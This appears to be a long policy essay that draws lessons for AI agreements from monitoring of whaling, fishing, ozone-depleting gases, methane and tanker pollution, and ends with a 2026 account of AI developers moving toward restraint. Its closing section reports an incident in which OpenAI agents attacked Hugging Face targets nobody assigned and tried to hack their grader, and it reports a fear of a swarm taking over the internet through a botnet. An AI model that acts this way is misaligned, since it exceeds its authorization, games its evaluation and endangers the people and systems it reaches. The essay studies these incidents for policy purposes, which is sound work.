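Governments have four main tools for monitoring fishing. Onboard observers record the catch. Logbooks are the crew's record of what it caught and threw back. Satellite transponders report a ship's position, either privately to a government (a vessel monitoring system, or VMS) or publicly through the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio signal meant to prevent collisions. A captain can switch AIS off or broadcast a false position. Radar satellites can find ships with their transponders off, even at night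 or through cloud, by sending pulses down to the sea and measuring what bounces back. Radar shows neither a ship's name nor its catch, but it needs no cooperation from anyone on board.

Who can punish a ship for breaking fishing rules depends on where it is. A state controls fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast and can license foreign boats, keep them out or seize them. Englander reports in *Are unauthorized foreign vessels deterred from fishing inside Exclusive Economic Zones?* that these zones cover about 39 percent of the ocean's surface and account for more than 95 percent of the marine catch. Beyond them are the high seas, where every country may fish. Normally only the state whose flag a ship flies can punish it there, so a fleet whose own government wants it to cheat runs little risk.

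### False returns from the whaling fleets

In 1946 fifteen countries signed a convention on whaling. Its commission set catch limits, seasons and minimum sizes, and fully protected some species. Each government reported its own fleet's catch, and the Soviet Union began falsifying its catch reports in 1948, the year the convention took effect.

In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham use secret Soviet industry reports and interviews with former whalers to estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and that the government left 178,726 of them out of its reports. Of the 48,721 humpbacks the fleets killed in the Antarctic, the government reported 2,710. Two fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks there in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, and shore whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand closed because there were too few whales to catch.

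The false figures also led the commission to make a bad rule. In the North Pacific, Soviet crews killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported males instead. To take pressure off the males, the commission lowered the minimum size from 11.6 to 9.2 metres, which encouraged whalers to hunt the females that the Soviet fleets had already depleted.

Soviet inspectors sailed with the whaling fleets, so the state was almost certain to detect illegal catches, but the inspectors answered to the ministry that wanted the fleets to meet their targets. In 1968, inspectors with the Dalniy Vostok fleet began the season by penalizing crews for taking illegal whales, and output fell to 58 percent of the monthly target. The ministry then told inspectors and captains to work together to meet the plan, and the inspectors' report describes the "large-scale extermination of undersized whales"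 that followed.

Foreign whalers suspected some of this. Soviet fleets returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, and said they had found them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Sidney Holt, one of three scientists the commission had asked to assess Antarctic stocks, found the Soviet data so erratic that the group ignored most of them. But no government formally objected. The convention had no procedure for reporting another country's violations, and the Norwegians feared that an accusation would drive the Soviet Union out of the agreement.

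### What the observers changed and what they missed

Norway proposed international observers for whaling in 1954, but the scheme did not start until 1972. Soviet delegates kept finding reasons to wait. They first wanted Norway and the Netherlands to rejoin the convention, then a ratified deal on national quotas, then a larger Soviet share. At one point they would accept observers only from communist countries. Japan, whose whalers were also misreporting their catch, helped delay the scheme.

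According to a secret Soviet report from 1961, 60 percent of the whales that Soviet fleets were killing in the Antarctic were taken in violation of the rules, and the fleets would lose all of that illegal catch if foreign inspectors came aboard. Soviet officials resisted inspection because they expected it to stop the illegal whaling.

In each of the last four Antarctic whaling seasons before the observer scheme began, Soviet fleets took more than twice their quota. The mass illegal catches stopped after 1972. Observers probably deserve some of the credit, but whales had also become scarce, so there was less to gain by cheating, and the International Whaling Commission replaced its pooled quota with a separate one for each species at about the same time. The growing scarcity may also help explain why the Soviet Union finally let observers on board.

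Some cheating continued even with observers aboard. *New data on Soviet blue whale catches in the eastern North Pacific*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, describes records of 17 blue whales that Soviet fleets killed off Washington and Oregon between July and September 1972. The commission had banned killing blue whales in the North Pacific from 1966. Both Soviet factory ships carried Japanese observers at the time, who reported eight undersized whales of other species and "no serious infractions". The year before, with no observers, the Soviet fleets had killed seven blue whales in the North Pacific.

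A single observer could not be on deck day and night. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, catcher boats radioed ahead when they had killed a protected whale, and the factory ship's crew then had to keep the observer elsewhere for about half an hour while they cut up the carcass. Japan and the Soviet Union had agreed to inspect each other's fleets, and Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that Japanese observers knew about at least some of the illegal catches and went along with them. Each government paid the observers it nominated, and Japan was buying Soviet whale meat.

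### Cameras and logbooks

Crews can't distract a camera in the same way. In July 2015 Australia introduced cameras in several fisheries, including one for tuna and billfish and one that uses gillnets, hooks and traps. AFMA, the national regulator, says cameras are now legally required in some fisheries. *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) compares how much fish crews logged as caught and discarded, for a given amount of fishing, in the first two years with cameras and in the previous six. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Electronic Monitoring on Fishing Vessels Improves Self-Reporting* (2019) summarizes the result as less misreporting and more accurate logbooks.

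It is harder to tell whether the crews also fished differently. If reported discards rise after the cameras arrive, crews may be throwing back more fish or reporting more of what they throw back. Logbooks alone can't show which, and a proper test would need an independent record of the catch from before the cameras. More honest reporting is still valuable, as the sperm whale mistake shows, because regulators use logbooks to set limits, but it is only weak evidence that crews showed more restraint.

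### The ships that broadcast nothing

Public tracking data leave out most of the world's industrial fishing vessels. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) trained software to find ships in radar images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 and identify which were fishing vessels. The images covered more than 15 percent of the ocean, where over three quarters of industrial activity takes place. They compared these ships with 53 billion positions broadcast by ships through AIS, the public tracking system. Between 72 and 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in the public data, compared with 21 to 30 percent of cargo, energy and other vessels. AIS data alone had suggested that Europe and Asia fished about equally, but the radar images showed that 70 percent of fishing vessels were in Asia.

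A ship missing from AIS isn't necessarily breaking the law. Many countries don't require every boat to carry the system, reception is poor in some crowded waters, and a government may be tracking the boat privately through VMS. Radar can help clear a fleet of suspicion. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* found almost no vessels, broadcasting or not, in the waters of French Polynesia and Kiribati, which suggests no large hidden fleet was working there. Such evidence could help in an assurance problem.

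Governments had plenty of evidence about fishing in the waters around North Korea. Jaeyoon Park and colleagues studied the 2017 and 2018 seasons with AIS, radar, daytime photographs and night images that pick up the bright lamps of squid boats. Global Fishing Watch's *New Technology Unveils Massive Illegal Fishing by Dark Fleets in North Korea* (2020) reports that they found hundreds of industrial vessels from China, probably in breach of United Nations sanctions, which caught almost half a billion dollars' worth of squid. North Korea's small boats went further out, into Russian waters, and some later washed ashore in Japan with no crew or with human remains aboard.

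Before the study appeared in 2020, the team repeated its analysis for 2019 and counted at least 790 Chinese vessels with a catch worth about $240 million. On one day in May 2020, radar detected more than 600 trawlers back in North Korean waters. All of this happened before publication, so it doesn't show whether the study had any effect. But the fishing was already known. The South Korean coast guard had watched the boats pass through its waters, and a UN panel's reports in 2019 and 2020 included complaints from member states, though these put the fleet at only about 200 vessels. China replied that it had banned fishing there, and it called other suspected violations "baseless" or asked for more evidence.

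Paolo and colleagues found that the densest fishing in the world between 2017 and 2019 was west of the Korean peninsula, with a peak each May during China's closed season in its own waters. Activity there fell by 85 percent during the pandemic, when North Korea shut its borders, a drop that better tracking does not explain.

### The same satellites, different coastguards

Since AIS data are available for most of the world, researchers can compare places that differ mainly in what the coastal state does about foreign boats. Englander compared fishing just inside and just outside the 200-mile line. Governments did not base that distance on fish stocks, so boats have much the same chance of a good catch on either side. Any sharp difference in unauthorized foreign fishing between the two sides should therefore come from the coastal state's control.

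Unauthorized foreign fishing was 81 percent lower just inside the boundaries of exclusive economic zones than just outside them, but ten zones, including those of Argentina, Canada, Iceland, Norway and Peru, accounted for 97 percent of that effect. Another 56 zones had a small effect, and 112 had none. Some of the 112 had too little foreign fishing near the boundary to measure, but in 83 of them, including most of Africa's, Englander estimated slightly more unauthorized fishing inside than outside.

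The waters that deterred foreign boats were those with the most valuable fishing near the line. Englander thinks governments enforce where the fish are worth more than the cost of patrol ships and aircraft. In AIS data, a captain who switches off the transponder at the line looks the same as one who turns back. That could exaggerate the 81 percent figure, but it would not easily explain why the effect is concentrated in waters worth guarding.

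Foreign fishing in Indonesia fell sharply after the government changed its policy. From November 2014 it stopped renewing permits for 1,132 foreign-built or foreign-owned boats. It also banned transfers of fish between ships at sea, which can hide who caught what, and sank 318 boats for illegal fishing, mostly from Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia. *Rapid and lasting gains from solving illegal fishing* (Cabral, Mayorga and Clemence, 2018) found that AIS-recorded fishing by foreign boats fell by more than 90 percent and stayed low while such fishing grew elsewhere. Night-time satellite images, which don't depend on transponders, showed a 30 percent drop in the number of boats straight after the ban.

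Satellites were already tracking foreign boats off Indonesia before 2014, so the change was in the penalty for being there. The compliance condition implies that a heavier penalty can deter cheating even when the chance of getting caught stays the same. Losing a boat costs its owner far more than a fine.

Sinking boats may still have mattered less than the publicity suggested. The fall in tracked hours came mainly from Chinese, Thai, Taiwanese and South Korean boats, while most of the sunken boats came from other countries. Cancelled permits could explain much of the difference.

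Indonesia also didn't demand anything comparable of its own fleet. Cabral and colleagues estimate that total fishing effort fell by at least 25 percent, but domestic fishing soon began to rise, and the government was building 3,325 new boats. Their model of the skipjack tuna fishery predicts that catches will be 37 percent lower by 2035 if domestic fishing remains unmanaged, and 14 percent higher if the government limits it properly. Keeping foreign boats out was politically easier than limiting domestic ones, because the people who lost out couldn't vote in Indonesia.

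### Reserves without poachers

Two papers on industrial fishing inside marine protected areas, published in the same issue of *Science* in July 2025, seemed to contradict each other. They were *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, 2025) and *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025). Both combined AIS with radar.

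| | Raynor and colleagues | Seguin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Areas studied | 1,380 where the law bans industrial fishing | About 6,000 coastal areas, many of which allow it |
| Years | 2017–2021 | 2022–2024 |
| Main result | About 5 fishing vessels per 100,000 square kilometres, against 42 in unprotected coastal waters | Industrial fishing in 47 percent of areas |
| Radar detections missing from AIS | Almost 90 percent | 67 percent |

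Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of areas. Raynor, in *We tracked illegal fishing in marine protected areas*, reconciles the two by pointing out that ships mostly stay out where the law bans industrial fishing and go in where it doesn't. Seguin's finding that untracked vessels made up their highest share of detected vessels, 80 percent, in the areas with the strictest management category seems harder to fit with this. But the total number of vessels in those areas could still have been very small.

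Neither study shows whether the bans work. Seguin and colleagues found that an area's size and remoteness predicted fishing better than its management category did. University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* (2025) interprets this as a sign that governments put reserves where few ships were fishing anyway, which helps them meet international targets for protected ocean. Raynor also allows for this explanation. This is the same selection effect as with treaties, applied to areas of sea. Englander's result is more convincing on this point because governments did not draw the 200-mile line to avoid good fishing grounds.

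### The four tests

Better monitoring rarely came before an agreement. The whaling convention was 26 years old when the observers arrived, and Indonesia acted alone. There is some evidence that tracking reduces illegal fishing within one country's waters. Raynor reports that signs of illegal fishing around Costa Rica's Cocos Island fell substantially after the authorities began tracking vessels by satellite and radar. But there a government was policing its own park, and tracking gave its patrols better information.

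The second test is whether behaviour changed or only reporting. Whaling passes because Soviet crews stopped taking protected whales in large numbers. The Australian logbooks show that reporting changed, but it is uncertain whether the catch did. Such records can mislead. Indonesia's VMS data show a steep rise in domestic fishing after 2014, but part of that rise came from more boats installing the transponders.

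Something else usually changed at the same time, such as whales becoming scarce, Indonesia cancelling permits or North Korea closing its border. The North Korean case comes close to the fourth test, which is about good monitoring in bad political conditions. Between 2017 and 2020, outsiders became far better able to see the fishing, but China's public position barely changed and the trawlers returned each season.

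### Power over other people's boats

A coastal state can punish a foreign boat that comes within its reach. It can board the boat, fine the owner or, as in Indonesia, sink the boat, all without permission from the boat's home country. Governments have similar power over AI companies on their own territory, as the American export controls on Anthropic's models showed, but not over a rival's data centres.

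Two governments that agreed to limit AI would be in a position closer to that of the whaling nations. Each would be policing an industry it wanted to succeed, and each would depend on the other's reports or on whatever observers the other let in. The 1972 scheme shows the risk of relying on one observer to cover every shift, or on inspectors whose employer benefits from the violations. The United States and China have too little in common for their inspectors to collude as the Soviets and Japanese did, but AI companies that invest in one another or rent each other's chips might have reason to be lenient with each other.

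Finding a ship also doesn't show who is responsible for it. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* describes owners who hide behind complex corporate structures, and foreign owners in Indonesia had put boats under local names. A developer trying to evade a limit on compute could rent chips through a front company in a third country, and an inspector who found the data centre would still have to work out whose model was being trained there.

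Even a coastal state's authority depends on other countries accepting its maritime boundary. *Improving China's maritime law enforcement operations against overfishing* argues that China should consider sinking foreign boats that ignore repeated warnings. It describes a Vietnamese boat that sank in April 2020 after colliding with a Chinese coastguard ship near the Paracel Islands, which Vietnam also claims. China regarded the incident as law enforcement, while Vietnam regarded it as an attack on its fishermen. Neither the United States nor China accepts the other's authority over its AI industry, so each would probably regard a penalty imposed by the other as an attack too.

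Control over advanced chip sales may be the nearest equivalent to a coastguard's power. A country that makes the chips can stop selling them to a rival it catches breaking an agreement, without entering the rival's territory. This deters cheating only if the rival is buying the chips. A government that has already cut off sales would have to resume them as part of the deal before it could threaten to stop them again.

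## Did better measurement of pollution change what countries do?

Satellites counted the Chinese trawlers off North Korea, but the trawlers returned the next season. During the same years, air samples revealed that Chinese factories were making a banned gas, and most of that production stopped. This is probably the clearest success for monitoring in any international agreement, but the treaty banning the gas also had several kinds of support that the sanctions on North Korea lacked.

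### The gas that stopped disappearing

Factories once used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. When it reaches the upper atmosphere, sunlight breaks it down and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to phase out such gases under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and production of CFC-11 should have ended everywhere by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, but the leak should shrink every year. Scientists know roughly how fast sunlight destroys CFC-11, so they can estimate how much is still escaping from how quickly its concentration in the air falls.

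Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Leaks from old foam could explain the rise only if they had roughly doubled. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which pointed to a northern source. In autumn samples from Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with industrial gases from eastern Asia. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of the apparent increase.

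Two stations closer to the source, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, narrowed the search. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined the stations' readings with weather models to work out where the polluted air had come from. According to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, written by members of the team, eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This more than doubled its emissions and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Most of the increase came from Shandong, Hebei and the provinces around them. If the factories had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south, no station would have been near enough to locate them.

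Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before 2013. Eastern China's emissions fell to about 5,000 tonnes a year, and the drop came before the pandemic closed any factories. But the illegal production left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in foam around the world, which will leak for decades.

This kind of monitoring largely avoids the transparency-security trade-off. Air crosses borders, so other countries can sample it without the emitter's permission. A sample taken on a Japanese island shows that a Chinese factory is breaking the rule but reveals very little else about it. A data centre emits nothing comparable that would show what its chips are computing.

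### Who made the factories stop?

The Chinese government was looking for illegal producers long before 2018. According to Cooling Post, a refrigeration industry news site, the environment ministry said it had dealt with 14 cases of illegal CFC-11 production between 2010 and 2018 and destroyed about 84 tonnes. That is about 1 percent of the extra gas that eastern China was releasing in a single year, so either the inspectors were missing almost everything or local officials were not looking very hard.

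Outside pressure grew in 2018, when the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam makers were still using CFC-11. The Chinese embassy in London replied that inspectors had visited 19 of these companies, found CFC-11 at one, and were still investigating six, according to the agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. Inspectors had also found two companies making banned gases. That August they seized 30 tonnes in two raids, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*. By September 2019 the ministry had trained 370 local enforcement officers in the rules and the use of portable testing equipment, according to a document from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Ten chemical producers had also set up a whistle-blower hotline and a reward fund.

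The timing fits the idea that exposure led to enforcement, but not perfectly. Emissions of two related chemicals in eastern China, one of them an ingredient of CFC-11, fell a year or two before emissions of CFC-11. This suggests production was already dropping in 2017 and 2018, but Montzka and colleagues didn't publish their findings until May 2018. China was also closing polluting factories for other reasons in those years. The published measurements probably sped up the fall without being its only cause.

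### What the Montreal Protocol already had

The ozone treaty was already working when the measurements came. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before ratification, as Downs and colleagues pointed out, partly because chemical companies had found replacements. The supply of replacements may also help explain the cheating. Dialogue Earth's account suggests that some foam makers may have gone back to CFC-11 because the first generation of substitutes became scarcer in 2013, when limits on those began too.

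Rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch, through the Multilateral Fund. Many Chinese companies had received this money, according to NRDC's *Chilling News*. In 2018, the treaty's members responded to the CFC-11 findings by asking its secretariat to consult the Fund, a request that left open both cutting and increasing China's support.

The Protocol also barred its members from trading in the controlled gases with countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett has long argued that this ban changed countries' incentives more than anything else. Once most of the big producers and buyers had joined, a country outside the treaty lost its markets, so each new member gave the remaining countries another reason to join.

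These measures changed what countries gained from restraint and lost by refusing it, so they affected countries' willingness to cooperate as well as their compliance. The Chinese government also had little to lose by enforcing the ban, because the illegal gas made money for some foam and chemical makers but gave the state no strategic advantage. AI developers are in a much worse position. They have no substitute that offers the same profits and military uses without the danger, and neither the United States nor China would regard its leading AI companies as expendable.

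### Kyoto and Paris

Climate agreements have had good measurement without most of these supports. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012, filed an emissions inventory every year, and let foreign experts review it. Canada promised to bring its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 its own inventory showed them about 17 percent above the 1990 level. In December 2011 Canada announced it would leave the treaty. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, because Canada would have had to buy other countries' unused allowances.

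Canada had published the figures itself, so nobody needed to detect anything. A country that missed its target would have its limit for the next period cut by 1.3 times the shortfall, but it could avoid this penalty by withdrawing. In the compliance condition, p was close to 1, but the effective penalty for getting caught was almost zero.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped binding targets. Each country sets its own target, reports on its progress every two years, and answers questions from technical reviewers, who cannot impose penalties. Fewer than half of the members filed their first reports by the deadline at the end of 2024, although more than a hundred had filed by late 2025. The next reports are due at the end of December 2026. Countries have been even slower to set new targets, and fewer than twenty met the February 2025 deadline for targets covering the years to 2035.

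In late 2025 UNEP estimated that the world was heading for about 2.8°C of warming under current policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges. The projection was 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Some of the improvement may be due to the agreement, but solar power, wind power and batteries became far cheaper in the same decade, and the agreement's reporting system was not operating for most of that time.

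The United States had some of the world's most detailed emissions data when it left the Paris Agreement for the second time, in January 2026. The same month, President Trump announced that it would also leave the underlying UN climate convention. In 2025 the government had failed to send the UN its yearly emissions inventory, which the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, obtained through a freedom of information request and published. Later that year the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to stop requiring most large polluters to report their emissions. A government that loses interest in an agreement may also stop collecting the data that would show whether it is complying.

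### Alerts that nobody answers

Methane offers a newer test, because outsiders can now find individual leaks without help from the country concerned. UNEP runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which searches data from more than 30 satellite instruments for large plumes and notifies governments and operators. Methane causes about a third of today's warming but breaks down in about a decade, so stopping a leak helps quickly. Many large leaks are also cheap to fix, and the operator can sell the gas it saves. Information alone should therefore be more likely to prompt action on methane than on most other pollutants.

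Yet in June 2026 UNEP (2026) reported that only 13 percent of alerts receive a response, meaning that somebody investigates and sends information back, but doesn't necessarily repair anything. MARS had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries, and only ten countries had answered 80 percent of theirs. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said that with this technology, inaction is a choice rather than an oversight.

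The response rate to alerts from the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) has risen, though part of the increase may come from a change in counting. MARS sent 1,225 notifications in the first nine months of 2024, and recipients returned information about the source in only 15 cases, or about 1 percent, according to Argus Media. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* puts the 2025 rate at around 12 percent. The 2024 figure is the share of notifications that drew a response, while the later one is the share of leaking sites that did, according to New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026). The two measures can differ because one site can trigger many alerts.

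Response rates vary widely between countries. *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane 'super-emitters' since 2023* (Baker 2026) reports that in 2025 Argentina, Brazil and Mexico each had a response rate of 100 percent, Turkmenistan 21 percent, and the United States, which had the most sites (350), 2 percent. In the year to August 2026, the United States answered none of its 138 alerts, and Iran, Russia and China answered none of theirs (Aris 2026, *Turkmenistan starts plugging its methane mega-leaks*). The previous US administration had worked with MARS, and an operator in New Mexico fixed a small leak in 2024. This cooperation ended when Trump returned to office, although satellites could still detect leaks in Texas and New Mexico as well as before.

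Turkmenistan, by contrast, became more cooperative. In 2023 the *Guardian* reported that it had more of the largest methane leaks than any other country, and sources in its capital told the newspaper that this scrutiny led the government to start working with the UN. It has since stopped eight leaks, the first in November 2024. European Union rules may also have contributed. The Times of Central Asia's *Turkmenistan Methane Emissions Under Scrutiny After 192 UN Alerts* (2026) connects the alerts to these rules, which will make access to the EU gas market depend on methane emissions. Turkmenistan still answers only about a fifth of the UN's alerts.

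Some governments don't respond to alerts because they have no office to handle them or no legal power to make an oil company reply. The International Energy Agency's guidance is largely about fixing this. It sets out five steps, from assigning an official to recording the outcome, and suggests completing them within 30 days for the worst leaks. That would help governments that want to act but cannot, though the United States already has the expertise.

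*Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (Sustainability Online, 2026) reports that by November 2026 MARS had confirmed that 46 large sources in 13 countries had stopped emitting methane, five of them since June. One leak in Algeria had been running for almost 40 years. MARS counts a repair only after satellites show that emissions have ended, so these are real changes in behaviour.

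However, they are small compared with the total. The International Energy Agency sees no sign that methane from fossil fuels is falling. In 2021 governments launched the Global Methane Pledge, which aims to cut emissions by 30 percent from 2020 to 2030. The pledge now has 159 signatories, but it is not binding and sets no targets for individual countries, according to Health Policy Watch's *World falls far short of methane cut targets halfway to 2030 deadline*. Argus Media reports that under laws already in force, emissions will be about 5 percent higher in 2030 than in 2020.

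In June 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund lost contact with its satellite MethaneSAT, about 15 months after launch. MARS kept sending alerts because it draws on many instruments, but most of those look for single large plumes. MethaneSAT could measure the many small leaks across a whole oil field, which add up to a large share of the total. The Salata Institute's *An audit from orbit* (2026) reports that satellite data suggest some countries are miscounting their emissions, so better totals would matter for the pledge.

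### When somebody can punish

Within a country, where a regulator can fine polluters or discipline officials, monitoring clearly changes behaviour, though not always as intended. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors measured particle pollution only once every six days, on a public schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to estimate pollution at these sites on every day of the cycle, and found that the air was about 1.6 percent cleaner on monitored days. The gap was larger in counties at risk of breaking the federal standard, and cities issued more pollution warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped time the improvement to the schedule.

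The 1.6 percent gap is small, but it shows that the threat of federal penalties led people to reduce pollution, mainly on the days when it was measured. Developers would have a similar incentive under an AI agreement with inspections on a published schedule, and they could move computing jobs between days more easily than a factory can move production.

In China, local officials ran the air monitors and had a reason to report false data, because their promotion depended partly on the readings. From 2012 the central government installed automatic monitors that sent data directly to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and after each city's switch. Reported levels of coarse particles jumped by 35 percent and stayed higher. Satellite readings showed no matching jump in actual pollution, so officials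 had been understating it. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, as residents learned how polluted their air had been.

Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, found that local governments in China also took more action against polluting firms near the new monitors, and that pollution there fell. The effect was stronger where officials had career reasons to meet their targets. Beijing wanted cleaner air and controlled the officials' careers, so it could act on accurate information, whereas no authority has similar control over the United States and China.

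### Bigger promises, similar payments

*An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested the Paris Agreement's approach in a laboratory. People played in groups for real money. Each group proposed a collective target, each player pledged a contribution, and everyone then decided how much to pay. Groups that paid too little risked a large loss. In some groups, the players reviewed one another. Review raised targets and pledges but had only a small effect on what players paid. It carried no penalty, so a player could pledge generously and then pay less.

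*Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), an earlier experiment by the same two economists, varied how precisely the players knew the total needed to avoid disaster. Most groups paid enough when the players knew the total exactly or almost exactly, but groups nearly always fell short when it could lie anywhere in a wide range. A known threshold makes each player's payment decisive if the others pay theirs, which makes the game an assurance problem. If the threshold is very uncertain, paying slightly less changes the risk only slightly, so everyone is tempted to pay less.

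The two experiments suggest that knowing where the danger lies can increase cooperation more than knowing what the other players are doing. Students playing for small sums are very different from governments, and AI may not have one sharp threshold that researchers could find. Still, the result is a reason to think that research on the dangers of AI could help people reach agreement as well as improve safety.

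### Rules that were easy to check

Negotiators can also change a rule to fit the checks they already have. *Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell 1994) explains why oil tankers that had ignored limits on discharges at sea obeyed a later rule requiring separate ballast tanks. An empty tanker needs weight to stay stable, so crews used to fill the cargo tanks with seawater, then pump it out, along with the leftover oil, before the next loading. To catch an illegal discharge, somebody had to spot the slick, show that it broke the limit, link it to a particular ship, and persuade the ship's home country to prosecute.

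The later rule required large new tankers to keep the seawater in separate tanks, where it never touched oil. An inspector could look for these tanks in any port at any time in the ship's life, whereas a slick disperses within days. An owner who wanted a tanker without them also needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it. None of these had much to gain from breaking the rule, so most attempts to break it failed before the ship was launched.

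Mitchell points out that owners had more reason to evade the equipment rule than the discharge limits, because separate tanks added millions of dollars to the cost of a ship and earned nothing, while reducing discharges saved some oil to sell. Yet by the early 1990s more than nine in ten tankers had the required equipment. The comparison is unusually good because the industry, the oceans and most of the governments were the same, although ports had also gained the power to detain ships.

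An AI agreement could copy this by putting requirements on chips or data centres while a few manufacturers are still building them. The analogy is limited because separate tanks made it physically difficult to pollute, while a chip that meets every specification could still run a forbidden training job unless the hardware can distinguish that job from permitted ones.

### The four tests

The first test is whether monitoring improved before the agreement. Scientists were measuring CFC-11 in the air years before the Montreal Protocol, and their evidence of ozone loss helped bring it about, but this work showed the danger rather than providing a way to catch violations. Monitoring stations traced the gas to eastern China decades after the protocol. MARS started in 2023, two years after the methane pledge. Countries adopted the tanker rules without waiting for better instruments.

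The second test is whether behaviour changed or only reporting did. CFC-11 is the strongest case, because the gas itself declined. The repaired methane leaks also pass, on a much smaller scale. The Chinese air monitors at first changed only the reports, and the American ones changed behaviour on one day in six.

In most of these cases, something besides measurement was also changing. China was closing polluting factories for other reasons, Europe was preparing its gas import rules when Turkmenistan began repairs, and detention in port was introduced along with the tanker equipment. It is particularly hard to credit the Paris reporting system with lower projections of warming because clean energy also became cheaper.

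The fourth test is what happens when monitoring stays good but politics worsens. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol even though its emissions inventories were accurate, and the United States stopped responding to methane alerts while the satellites still worked. The US government then began to dismantle its own measurements, so the American case met the test's condition only briefly.

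## What has moved AI developers and governments towards restraint so far?

AI developers loosened one of their best-known promises of restraint early in 2026, then made new promises late in the year. Methods for checking on rivals barely improved in between, so something else must explain most of the change. Nearly all the evidence about the developers' motives comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both spent part of the year preparing to go public, so they had commercial reasons to look responsible, whatever their other motives.

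### From a dropped promise to a call for a slowdown

In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy still provides for delay, but only until Anthropic either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control or has used up its lead.

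In June, Anthropic asked for rules that would bind everyone. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a policy framework that included mandatory audits of frontier models. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the employees' statement on pacing followed at the end of that month.

Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face attack. By his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the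 internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

He also explained why a slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023. Models were then too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. By 2026 he thought that even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the payoff table, he had come to value an open race less and mutual restraint more, for reasons unrelated to how well he could check on OpenAI.

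His plan had three steps, which depended on others to different degrees. First, Anthropic committed immediately and on its own to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and some kinds of coordination would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

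Other chief executives responded within days. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the consensus followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI threatened humanity. Sam Altman of OpenAI called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would adopt them too, without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk also agreed that development should slow down. Altman's version was mild, and Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

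### A hotline and an accord

By mid-September, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

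A hotline is a form of trust-building, meaning a step that changes beliefs about a rival's intentions. It carries only what each side chooses to report, so it doesn't limit or verify what either side does. A government that uses it promptly after an embarrassing accident gives its rival some evidence of good faith. But OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion with its own tests, so a government may not know what it ought to report.

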